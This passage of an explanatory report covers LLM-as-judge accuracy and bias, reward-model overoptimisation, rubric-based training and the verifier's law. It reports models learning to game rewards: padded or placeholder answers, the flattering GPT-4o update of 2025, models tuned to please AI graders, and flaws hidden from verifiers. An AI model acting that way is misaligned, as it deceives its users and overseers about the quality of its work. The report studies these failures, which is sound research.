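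| Judge | Agreement with human verdict | Kappa | Cost of 200 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 0.72 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 0.66 | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.68 | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default setting | 84.0% | 0.66 | $7.07 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | 0.57 | $0.71 |
| Fail every proof | 71.5% | 0 | $0 |

The two best cheap judges did as well as the frontier models at roughly 1 to 10% of the cost. The sample is too small to show which of the top four is best, and GPT-OSS averaged only 85.1% over four runs. The raw percentages are high partly because most of the proofs failed, as the last row shows.

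Grayzel also combined the three cheap judges into a panel that passes a proof either by majority vote or only when all three judges pass it. Human graders had passed 341 of the 1,000 proofs. The majority panel passed 418, including 107 that the human graders had failed, and rejected 30 that they had passed. The unanimous panel passed 310, including only 45 that the human graders had failed, but it rejected 76 that they had passed. Overall agreement with the human graders was similar, at 86.3% for the majority panel and 87.9% for the unanimous panel.

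The choice therefore depends on which error is worse. Someone who publishes a list of solved problems would want unanimity, while someone looking for promising proofs to send to an expert would prefer the majority, because the expert can catch the extra incorrect proofs it passes. Grayzel had predicted that unanimity would have the highest overall agreement on 600 proofs he had set aside, but it only tied for highest. The trade-off appeared again on those proofs and on the ProofBench proofs. The ranking of the individual judges was less consistent, and Gemma went from worst to best on ProofBench.

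Requiring the three judges to be unanimous helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent. Individually, they passed about 28%, 18% and 10% of the 659 proofs that the human graders had failed. With independent errors, all three would have passed about 0.5% of those proofs, or 3 of them, but all three passed 45. Of those 45, 32 were close to passing, with a human grade of 4 or 5. The judges could only answer 0, 1, 6 or 7, so they had to round such a proof up to a pass or down to 0 or 1.

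Some of the human verdicts may be debatable too. GPT-5.5 re-graded 40 of the disputed proofs without seeing the earlier grades, and agreed with the human grader on 22 and with the panel on 18. Its decisions often depended on questions such as whether a student may cite a classical theorem without proving it, which greater mathematical ability wouldn't settle.

### Testing for bias

A judge has a position bias if it favours a text because it comes first or second. Researchers test for this by swapping the two texts and checking whether the judge still picks the same one. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) reports the share of verdicts that stay the same, while Chen and colleagues report the share that change. On the creative-writing pairs, the share that changed ranged from 10.6% for Kimi K2.6 to 78.7% for GPT-4o-mini, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 62%. A judge that chose at random would change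 its verdict in about half the pairs, so a rate below 50% could come from randomness alone, while a rate of 62% or more shows that the order affects the verdict. Averaging the verdicts from both orders stops the bias from favouring either text, but when the two verdicts conflict, the average gives little information about which text is better.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that position bias had almost disappeared from 2026 models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is also a 2026 model, so its 62% suggests that the improvement doesn't extend to every task. Long creative texts of similar quality are hard to tell apart, and an unsure judge may be more easily swayed by their order.

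The same October 2026 study found that all five 2026 language models it tested still showed length bias when they had to say which answer was better. A developer can test for this bias by padding an answer without adding anything useful and checking whether the verdict changes. Developers can also correct for it afterwards. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) gives the example of AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that adjusts each system's win rate for the length of its answers.

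Such a correction is harder to justify for stories. Reddit users preferred the longer story in 65% of LitBench's original pairs, and some of those stories may have been better because they had room to develop. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* measures most biases by adding a distraction to examples with a known correct answer and counting how often the judge still chooses that answer. Stories have no correct answer, so a researcher can show that padding changed the verdict but can't always show that the new verdict is wrong.

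A judge may also prefer texts by the same model or by others from the same company. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) explains that a simple comparison can't establish this, because a company's models may have written the better texts. Researchers therefore use regression to compare texts of equal quality. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) does this for both kinds of preference. In QEDBench, Gonzalez and colleagues used the experts' grades as the measure of quality and allowed for how strict each judge was overall. The remaining preference for a judge's own model family was between −0.014 and +0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is negligible. However, two of the judges gave slightly higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting.

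The only available measure of a story's quality is readers' ratings, and readers disagree. Tutone and colleagues call their judge's preference for AI stories a self-preference, but the judge was a Llama model and none of the five writers was. It seems to have preferred a style that models from different companies share. One possible cause is that the later stages of training, which make a model's own stories more predictable, also teach it to prefer predictable stories. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested this with small open models and found that those stages barely changed their preferences as judges. Whatever the cause, a panel of judges from different companies would not remove a preference they all share.

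## What goes wrong when a system is trained on an imperfect criterion?

A judge that makes mistakes can still rank two systems correctly if its mistakes affect both equally. Mistakes do more harm in training, because the procedure reinforces whatever the judge scores highest, including the outputs it overrates. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, and its effect can be calculated exactly in the simplest case.

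### Picking the best of 100

Suppose a model writes 100 stories for one prompt and a judge scores each. The score is S = Q + E, where Q is the story's quality and E is the judge's error. Q and E are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

A perfect judge would pick the story with the highest Q. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.51 on average, so the chosen story would be 2.51 standard deviations better than a typical one. The real judge picks the highest S instead. S has variance 2, so the winning score averages 2.51 × √2 = 3.55. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of a score is quality, which in this case becomes

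E[Q | S = s] = s × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E)) = s / 2

The chosen story's expected quality is therefore about 1.77. The other half of its score is error that happened to favour it. To reach an expected quality of 2.51 with this judge, the model would have to write about 3,000 stories instead of 100.

That is wasteful but fairly harmless. Under these assumptions a larger choice always helps, and quality keeps rising with the score, only more slowly.

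### When the system finds the error

The earlier calculation assumes that a judge's errors are independent of the text, but in practice they usually depend on what is in it. Suppose that one story in 100 contains something the judge overrates so much that the story outscores every ordinary one, although its quality is only average. If at least one of the n stories is like this, the judge picks such a story and the expected quality is 0. Otherwise, the earlier calculation applies.

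| Stories to choose from | Expected quality, independent errors only | Expected quality, with the rare trick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.98 |
| 25 | 1.39 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.00 |

Quality now rises, peaks at around 25 stories, then falls back to where it started. The winning score keeps rising, so someone who watched only the score would see steady progress.

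Reinforcement learning can do more damage than choosing among 1,000 stories, because it changes the model. If a trick that appears in one attempt in 100 gets the top reward every time, training makes it more common until most stories contain it.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a similar case with five possible outputs, few enough to compute every expected value exactly. When the scorer overrated two rare, poor outputs, optimisation first raised the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.67, then lowered it to 0.40. A method that could make only limited changes finished at 0.60. But such limits help only if the overrated outputs are rare to begin with. When the scorer overrated an output that was already common, the limited method finished with a true reward of about 0.04, despite a score of 0.87.

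### The rise and fall, measured

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure this effect in language models trained on human preferences, but collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

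They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the optimised model's outputs are distributed as they were originally and grows as the two distributions separate. With d for its square root, the gold score changed as follows:

best of n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes how much optimisation helps at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce that gain as optimisation continues. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula from experiments with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

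Since independent errors can't make the gold score fall, Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, for example, the proxy may keep scoring longer answers higher well after the added length has stopped helping. Larger proxies and more data made the problem less severe. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model had much the same effect as stopping early.

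The experiments used GPT-3 models and a reward model in place of people, so they leave out any gap between the labels and what people really want. The shape of the curve has held up well, though. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, when quality is measured by GPT-4's judgments.

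Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how much more data would help. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The largest gain in gold score grew extremely slowly, roughly with √(log M) for M comparisons. In the idealised version of the formula, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the attainable gain by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxy, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that growth is slow.

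A proxy's own scores don't help you choose between proxies. In a best-of-n test in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), the standard reward model gave its chosen answers the highest scores of the three models compared, but the gold model gave those answers the lowest.

### Flattery and a leaderboard

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The company began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become flattering and too ready to endorse whatever users told it. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

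That is OpenAI's diagnosis of several simultaneous changes, not the result of an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. During testing, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked good and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. The trial relied on users' approval, as the new reward did, so it was poorly suited to revealing that the model had learned to seek approval. None of OpenAI's tests that could block a release specifically checked for flattery.

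Developers can also over-optimise a measure without training on it. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, and their votes become ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could privately test many versions of their models there and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 versions in the run-up to releasing Llama 4.

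This is the best-of-100 problem again. If 27 versions are equally good and each rating has a random error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. Real versions differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead will be genuine, and new votes after the release would shrink the part due to error. The Arena's operators disputed several of the paper's claims, including its estimate of how much private testing raises a score.

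### Rubrics as rewards

Most tasks have no exact check, and since 2025 developers have increasingly trained models on rubrics instead. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical procedure. A strong model reads a reference answer to a medical or scientific question and writes a checklist of 7 to 20 items, some more important than others. The model in training writes 16 answers to the question. A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, scores each answer using the checklist, and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average.

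On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the best version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on the same judge's plain ratings from 1 to 10. GPT-4o-mini also graded this test, so part of the gain may be skill at satisfying that particular grader. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions with an answer key, the gain was 7%.

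Reference answers also produced about two thirds of the improvement without rubrics in a further test on 1,000 HealthBench prompts. Training on plain ratings gave a score of 23.9%, ratings with a reference answer gave 31.7%, and rubrics written from reference answers gave 35.9%.

A Scale AI team that included three of the same researchers later checked the training judge against a panel of three stronger models from different companies (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*). At regular intervals, they took the rubric items for which the model had newly earned credit and measured the share that all three panel models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges tended to make the same kinds of mistake,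 most often giving full credit when an item asked for two things and the answer supplied only one.

A better judge therefore solves much of the problem, but it doesn't correct flaws in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained with the stronger judge against those of the original model. The panel's three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

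The rubrics may explain this, because items that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while items that check for errors or unwanted material carried 8.6%. It is easy to list the facts a good answer should mention and much harder to list every way it might mislead or ramble, so the model learned to write longer answers with more claims, some of them false. The study did not test this explanation by changing the balance of the rubrics, and no people judged the final comparison. But model judges often favour longer answers, and this panel preferred the shorter ones, so a length bias can't easily explain the result.

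In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked performance throughout training and found the same rise and fall that Gao's team had seen. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model every 20 steps on questions from a different source. On HealthBench's hard questions, the score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave climbed to 72%. On science questions, Claude's grades fell by more than 20 points from their peak. By then the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the maximum length.

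Their remedy is to leave out a random 30% to 50% of the rubric items at each step, so that no trick earns a reward every time. Late in training, leaving out half raised the score Claude gave by 2 points on the medical questions and 7 on the science questions. It made little difference to the best score at any point in training (31.5% against 31.2% on the medical questions), so a developer who stopped at the right moment would gain little from leaving items out. But developers can't identify that moment from the training judge's score, and Claude cost 20 times as much to run as the training judge.

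With an ordinary rubric, researchers may struggle to tell which weakness a model is exploiting. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this problem by adding known biases to the judge and studying how the model learns to exploit them.

### Rewards for writing

Stories are a harder test because nobody has a reference answer for a good one. Ordinary reward models are also a risky starting point. *StoryAlign* (2026) found that they often favour machine-written stories over human ones, so training a model on them would push it further towards the machine style.

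At the Chinese company Alibaba, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, built a reward model from more than 4,000 pairs of story passages that professional screenwriters had compared, along with pairs on which several language models agreed. It writes an analysis of both passages before choosing one. On 500 new pairs it agreed with screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A conventional reward model managed 54.1%. (On LitBench's Reddit stories, the conventional kind had done better than the kind that reasons first. The Reddit data included ten times as many human judgements, which may have something to do with it.)

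The researchers then used the reward model to train a story-writing model, and people compared stories written for 300 new prompts. These readers preferred the trained model to its untrained starting point in 72.4% of comparisons and preferred the starting point in 17.5%, with the rest tied. They preferred the trained model to Gemini 2.5 Pro in 59.1% of comparisons and preferred Gemini in 25.4%. When two story-writing models differed only in the reward model used to train them, the one trained with the more accurate reward model won 62.7% of the time. So a reward model that is wrong on nearly a third of close pairs can still improve a model's stories enough for readers to notice. This is better evidence than most in this area because people did the final judging, but they worked for the same project and may have shared the screenwriters' tastes.

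*POLARIS* trained a small, 9-billion-parameter model on fewer than 1,400 prompts for just under $500. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored each story using a rubric with six kinds of merit and ten kinds of fault. The researchers derived each prompt from a published short story and added that story to the group of attempts, so the model could learn from something better than its own work.

The researchers revised the rubric as they discovered its weaknesses. Models rewarded for the merits it listed increasingly wrote purple prose, so the researchers added a penalty for overwrought language. Very short stories scored too well because they had fewer sentences to find fault with, so the reward now also depends on length.

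In the evaluation, Gemini 3 Flash, the training judge, rated the small model 134 Elo points above Qwen3.5-27B, a model three times its size, on prompts like those used in training. That gap implies a win rate of about 68%. But human readers who didn't know which model had written which story found the two about equal. They clearly preferred the small model to the version before training, so the improvement was real, but the training judge seems to have overestimated it.

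### A prover that marks its own work

A proof checker gives an exact reward for formal proofs, but proofs in ordinary prose need another source of reward. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company DeepSeek trained a model to supply it. Experts scored model-written proofs as 0, ½ or 1, and a verifier learned to list a proof's faults and predict the score. A verifier rewarded only for the right score could still invent faults, so a second model checked that the listed faults were real.

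The researchers then used the verifier's score as the reward for training a prover. The prover also had to assess its own proof, and it received a higher reward for reporting a flaw than for claiming that a flawed proof was correct. As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, so the researchers ran the verifier many times on each difficult proof, kept the faults that were confirmed on checking, and trained the verifier on the results. A fixed reward model isn't updated as the model it trains learns to exploit its errors.

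For some internal tests, DeepSeek used the trained verifier itself to decide which proofs were correct, which is the weakest evidence here. But its experts also graded the model's proofs on the olympiad benchmark of Luong and colleagues, giving it 99.0% on the easier half and 61.9% on the harder half. Using a lot of compute per problem, the model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. The verifier used in training can't have been badly wrong about proofs at that level. It is still unclear whether the same method works for research proofs, where the experts who label the first examples disagree more often.

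### Why the stories become alike

Even a reward that scores every story correctly can make a model's stories too similar. Suppose a model can write a ghost story that scores 8.0 or a comedy that scores 7.9. It earns the highest average reward by writing the ghost story every time. Each score is accurate, but a reader who asks for ten stories gets ten ghost stories.

*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) measures how much a model's stories for the same prompt differ in meaning. Stories by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, varied 42% as much as human stories. On average, ten of the model's stories covered about two of nine possible genres.

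One of their tests suggests that the later stages of training are a cause. They started from the version of Llama that had only learned to predict text, trained it further on fiction, and then added a growing share of the changes that had turned the original into a chatbot. As the share grew, the model got better at following the prompt and finishing its stories, but the stories became less varied. Those changes include instruction training as well as training on preferences, so the test doesn't show how much of the lost variety is due to the reward.

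Their solution was to reward variety directly. The model writes ten stories for a prompt, and a language model labels the genre, tone and style of each. A story gets a higher reward if its labels and its characters' names are less common in the group. The bonus applies only to stories that pass a basic quality check, because otherwise the model could earn it by writing nonsense. After this training, the variation in meaning rose from 42% to 76% of the human level.

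That figure is fairly independent of the reward, which didn't include distance in meaning. People also compared the model with two others trained for variety, reading five stories for each of 30 prompts. They rated its diversity 3.87 out of 5, compared with 2.95 and 2.82 for the others, and its quality score of 4.02 matched the better of the two. They didn't rate the original Llama, so we don't know how large an improvement readers would see.

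The researchers also tried using distance in meaning as the reward. The distance reached 0.230, slightly above the previous 0.226. But on separate measures of tone and style, the stories were less varied than before reinforcement learning.

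## Has AI advanced fastest where success is easiest to check?

A chess engine's developers get an exact result from every game, while the developers of a story-writing model have to train it on a reward model's estimates of quality. If the quality of the reward matters so much, AI should have improved faster at tasks with a reliable check than at tasks without one. Jason Wei and Andrej Karpathy predicted this in 2025, and the results of 2026 allow a partial test.

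### What the two claims predict

Wei's "verifier's law", from *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify".

The first part compares tasks, and implies that ranking them by Wei's five properties should roughly match ranking them by how easily AI learns them. ("Proportional" can't be literal, since neither quantity has a unit.) The second part is absolute and hard to refute, because a defender can always say that an unsolved problem was impossible. But Wei does give a rough deadline. He expects that within "the next few years" AI will solve any solvable problem with all five properties.

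In *Verifiability*, Karpathy argues that an AI system can practise a checkable task and so may overtake the best human experts, as he expects in mathematics and programming. On other tasks, developers have to train it to imitate people or hope that skills it learned elsewhere carry over. He expects creative and strategic work to lag, along with tasks that need context and common sense. Improvement at writing stories would therefore contradict him only if it were about as fast as improvement at mathematics.

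Wei offers some evidence by noting that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved them. But he also observes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so the popular benchmarks include few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. They show that AI often masters tasks that are easy to check, but not how well it does on other tasks.

### The record in mathematics

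Mathematics provides the strongest evidence that AI advances fastest where success is easiest to check. FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a set of very hard problems whose answers a program can check. The writer Benjamin Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, predicted a top score of 32% by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September, as he reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

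Theoretical physics looks similar when the problems have definite answers. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, describes 50 unpublished research problems that would each take a world expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 98% of them correctly, at an average cost of under $3 per problem.

Famous open problems are a harder test because nobody knows the answers in advance. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, so the rate was over 60 times the earlier average. AI systems produced some of the solutions alone, and people produced others with a lot of AI help.

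Counts of solved problems can overstate recent progress. Thomas Bloom keeps a list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025. Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that people had solved some of these years earlier, but the list still marked them as open. Earlier solutions are less likely to have been overlooked for the hundred most-discussed problems, because many experts would know of them.

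djbinder's data also allow a finer test. A counterexample is often easier to check than a general proof, since one can sometimes verify it by direct calculation. If ease of checking drove everything, AI results should contain an unusual number of counterexamples. They don't. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found almost the same share, 78 of 372, in the results that OpenAI released in October. One possible reason is that a proof checker such as Lean makes both kinds about equally easy to verify. But more than half of the October results had no complete formal proof, so AI has also become much better at the kind of proof that still needs a reader.

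The October release also shows that being easy to check is far from a guarantee that a problem will be solved. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI had put about 4,000 open problems to its model. Of these, 372 (about 9%) have results, and about 6% are fully solved. Nobody knows how many of the rest current methods could solve, so this doesn't contradict the law, but it does show how heavily the law depends on the phrase "possible to solve".

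Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems comes close to holding ease of checking fixed. Each problem had no known solution when Epoch AI set it, but a program can check any proposed solution. One problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a 668-by-668 grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half of their places. A computer can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows in about a second. Finding such a grid is much harder, because there are 2^446,224 ways to fill it in.

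A comment on the newsletter Understanding AI counted 3 of the benchmark's 50 problems as solved by August 2026, mostly the less interesting ones. The count predates the autumn's results and is probably out of date. Still, most of the problems were unsolved at that point, even though all 50 had an excellent verifier from the first day. We therefore can't infer from an easy check when a problem will be solved or how significant the solution will be. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says the organisation relied on mathematicians' opinions to sort the problems by significance.

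### AlphaEvolve and the single problem

Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model proposes solutions, a program scores them, and the model builds its next proposals from the best ones. One problem suited to this method is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons with sides of length 1. The scoring program has to check that the small hexagons don't overlap and then measure the large one.

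This score is exact, and it also reflects small improvements. If a new arrangement shrinks the outer hexagon by a thousandth, the score improves slightly and the search can build on that arrangement. A proof checker gives no partial credit for a nearly finished proof.

The methods AlphaEvolve finds also don't have to work on new problems. Researchers normally test a machine learning system on problems it hasn't seen, because it may have learned tricks that work only on its training problems. But someone who wants the best arrangement of eleven hexagons can use a method that doesn't work for twelve.

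AlphaEvolve is therefore good evidence for the second part of Wei's law and weaker evidence for the first. It searches for one answer and leaves the language model unchanged, so its successes don't show how easily a model can learn a checkable skill. They also depend on someone finding a problem where the score measures exactly what people want, as it does for packing eleven hexagons. If the same procedure were used to write a story, it would run into the problem of imperfect rewards, and a more powerful search would only run into it sooner.

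### The record in tasks that need judgement

Writing has no comparable series of measurements. In 2024, literary experts rarely preferred GPT-4's film synopses to a leading novelist's, while in 2025 other experts mostly preferred a fine-tuned GPT-4o's passages to those of trained writers. The difference between these results is not a reliable measure of a year's progress, because the human opponents, the texts and the judges also changed. Chess ratings can compare engines from different years because developers can play the old engine against the new one. Researchers could do something similar with stories by giving one panel the work of models from several years, though the readers' tastes would still affect the measured rate of progress.

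Research is a better-measured example of work that needs judgement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is known for a plot of the "time horizon", the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long people take to do them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updates the plot with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

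Those two results show how good the models are, but not how fast they are improving. A model's evaluation designs could go from hopeless to nearly useful in a year, and the model would still have produced no useful ones.

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) do provide measurements over time. They asked 19 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, to propose studies of American politics. Each proposal had to pair an important question with a method that could answer it. Graders then compared the proposals with condensed versions of papers by James Snyder, a leading political economist, without knowing which were which. They judged separately which method would answer its question more convincingly and which question would teach us more.

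Graders preferred GPT-4's proposals on method only 9% of the time. From January 2026, almost all new frontier models beat Snyder's published work on method. Earlier models tended to compare states that adopted a policy with states that didn't, which makes it hard to tell whether the policy caused the difference. The newer ones looked for natural experiments, where an outside event affects one group and not another. The models still mostly lost on the importance of the question.

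No program can check either quality, so a simple version of the verifier's law wouldn't lead us to expect such a jump in one of them. This may be because social scientists have fairly settled standards for a convincing method. The human graders didn't consistently agree on which questions were better. If that explanation is right, expert agreement matters even where nobody can automate the check, which fits Wei's first property better than Karpathy's requirement of an automated reward. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Snyder, though, because some of his papers are decades old and methods have improved since then.

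Even in software, where tests are plentiful, progress on benchmarks overstates progress at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google had published on their internal use of AI. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. A benchmark task usually comes with a clear specification and a test, and much of an employee's work is supplying them.

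### Is ease of checking the cause?

Checkable fields have other advantages, most obviously money. Companies can sell software that writes code, and proving a famous conjecture brings publicity. But companies also invest in these fields partly because results can be checked. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) describes AI companies as focused on "number-go-up" tasks, whose results anyone can measure, and mentions data companies that sell such tasks for training. If developers invest in a field because they can measure progress there, investment is part of how the law works, not a rival explanation.

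The amount of training data is a less convincing alternative explanation, at least for stories, because people have written vastly more fiction than formal mathematics. AlphaProof started with only about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs, and it became strong because the checker could label millions of AlphaProof's own attempts. Nobody can generate a million new stories and reliably label the good ones.

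Ease of checking and money can't fully explain where AI has advanced fastest. AlphaProof did far better at olympiad number theory than at combinatorics, even though both had the same checker, developer and amount of computing per problem. Combinatorics may need a kind of idea that the system was worse at finding, or that its training material covered poorly.

A harder objection is that slow progress may only look slow because people measure it badly. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) shows how much the choice of measure matters. It tests "experimental research taste", the ability to design experiments and draw conclusions from them. The model decides which experiments to run on one of eight AI research problems, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs them. A model that reaches an expert's score with half the computing is scored as having twice the taste.

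By that measure, frontier models' taste has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. The best model in the original test, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human experts. But when Sherburn used the models' final scores instead, the doubling time was 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration.

Both trends can be accurate because experiments bring diminishing returns. Suppose an expert reaches 65 points after 20 hours of computing and 67 after 40. A model that reaches 67 points in 20 hours has scored about 3% higher than the expert did in the same time, but it has also doubled the expert's efficiency. Progress therefore looks much faster when plotted by efficiency than by score. Anyone who claims that AI improves faster at mathematics than at research judgement has to choose a measure for each field, and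 there is no common scale for comparing the two.

TasteVal also gives an objective score to something that sounds like a matter of opinion. Sherburn fixed the research problem in advance, so the test leaves out the choice of what to study. Mowshowitz (2026) suggests in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it may really measure experimental design. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) included the choice of problem. They gave models the literature up to 2025 and scored their proposals by how closely they matched what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell well short on concrete approaches. This score is also objective, but it counts a brilliant idea as a failure if nobody had it in 2026.

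The evidence supports a weaker law than Wei's. An easy, reliable check makes fast progress more likely and much easier to see. It is still unclear how much of the apparent gap between fields comes from each effect.

### Do skills carry over?

If training on mathematics and code also made models better at stories and research plans, the lack of a check in those fields would matter much less. To test this most cleanly, researchers would train one copy of a model on checkable tasks, give a second copy the same amount of different training, and have readers compare their work on uncheckable tasks without knowing which copy produced it. The available evidence is much less direct, because companies change many things between models.

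The improvement in political science methods is the most encouraging sign. It came after developers had spent heavily on reinforcement learning for mathematics and code, and looking for a flaw in a study resembles looking for a flaw in a proof. But the newer models were also trained on more recent papers and in other ways, so the timing alone doesn't establish the cause.

Other results suggest that general ability doesn't improve every kind of judgment equally. GPT-5 judged the fairness of board games more accurately than o3, but more advanced models weren't consistently better at predicting which games people would find fun. On pairs of creative texts, GPT-5.2 agreed with human annotators less often than a much smaller model did.

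Training models to satisfy graders may even have a downside. Mowshowitz says GPT-6.2 Astra has very high intelligence and very low wisdom. He says it solves extremely hard problems and is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, but struggles to work out what its user wanted. This is one commentator's reading of users' reactions, not a measurement. But we would expect this pattern if training had rewarded the model for satisfying graders and some of those graders' ratings poorly reflected what users wanted.

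### Is checking always easier than solving?

Wei's law applies to tasks that are easy to check, and Wei gives examples of tasks that aren't. People sometimes make the stronger assumption that checking is easier than solving in general, so humans will be able to supervise AI systems on work they couldn't do themselves.

Computer science has a standard counterexample. It is trivial to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends. Yet Alan Turing proved that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it stops. Even some very short programs are difficult to check. One such program goes through the even numbers greater than 2 in order and stops if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Determining whether it stops requires settling Goldbach's conjecture.

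The obvious reply is that a customer who wants a program that stops doesn't need to judge every program. The customer can reject the Goldbach program and ask for a simpler one. Likewise, someone who orders a pile of sand more than six inches high doesn't need a precision instrument to measure a pile of 6.0000001 inches, because they can ask for a higher pile.

This works well as long as unclear cases look unclear. It works less well against an author who wants to deceive, because a program can appear to do exactly what the customer asked and still contain a hidden flaw. The reader has to check the whole program to find a flaw that the author could have put anywhere. Reinforcement learning can create the same problem without any intent to deceive, since it favours any output the verifier accepts, including output with errors the verifier misses.

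One defence is to have a second AI system search for flaws. Finding a security hole in a large program may be very hard, but confirming a specific hole that someone has pointed out is usually much easier. It is difficult to know when to stop searching, though, because fixing each reported flaw doesn't show that none remain. When everyone misses a flaw, nobody records that checking failed, so a shortage of known failures of checking is weak evidence that they are rare.

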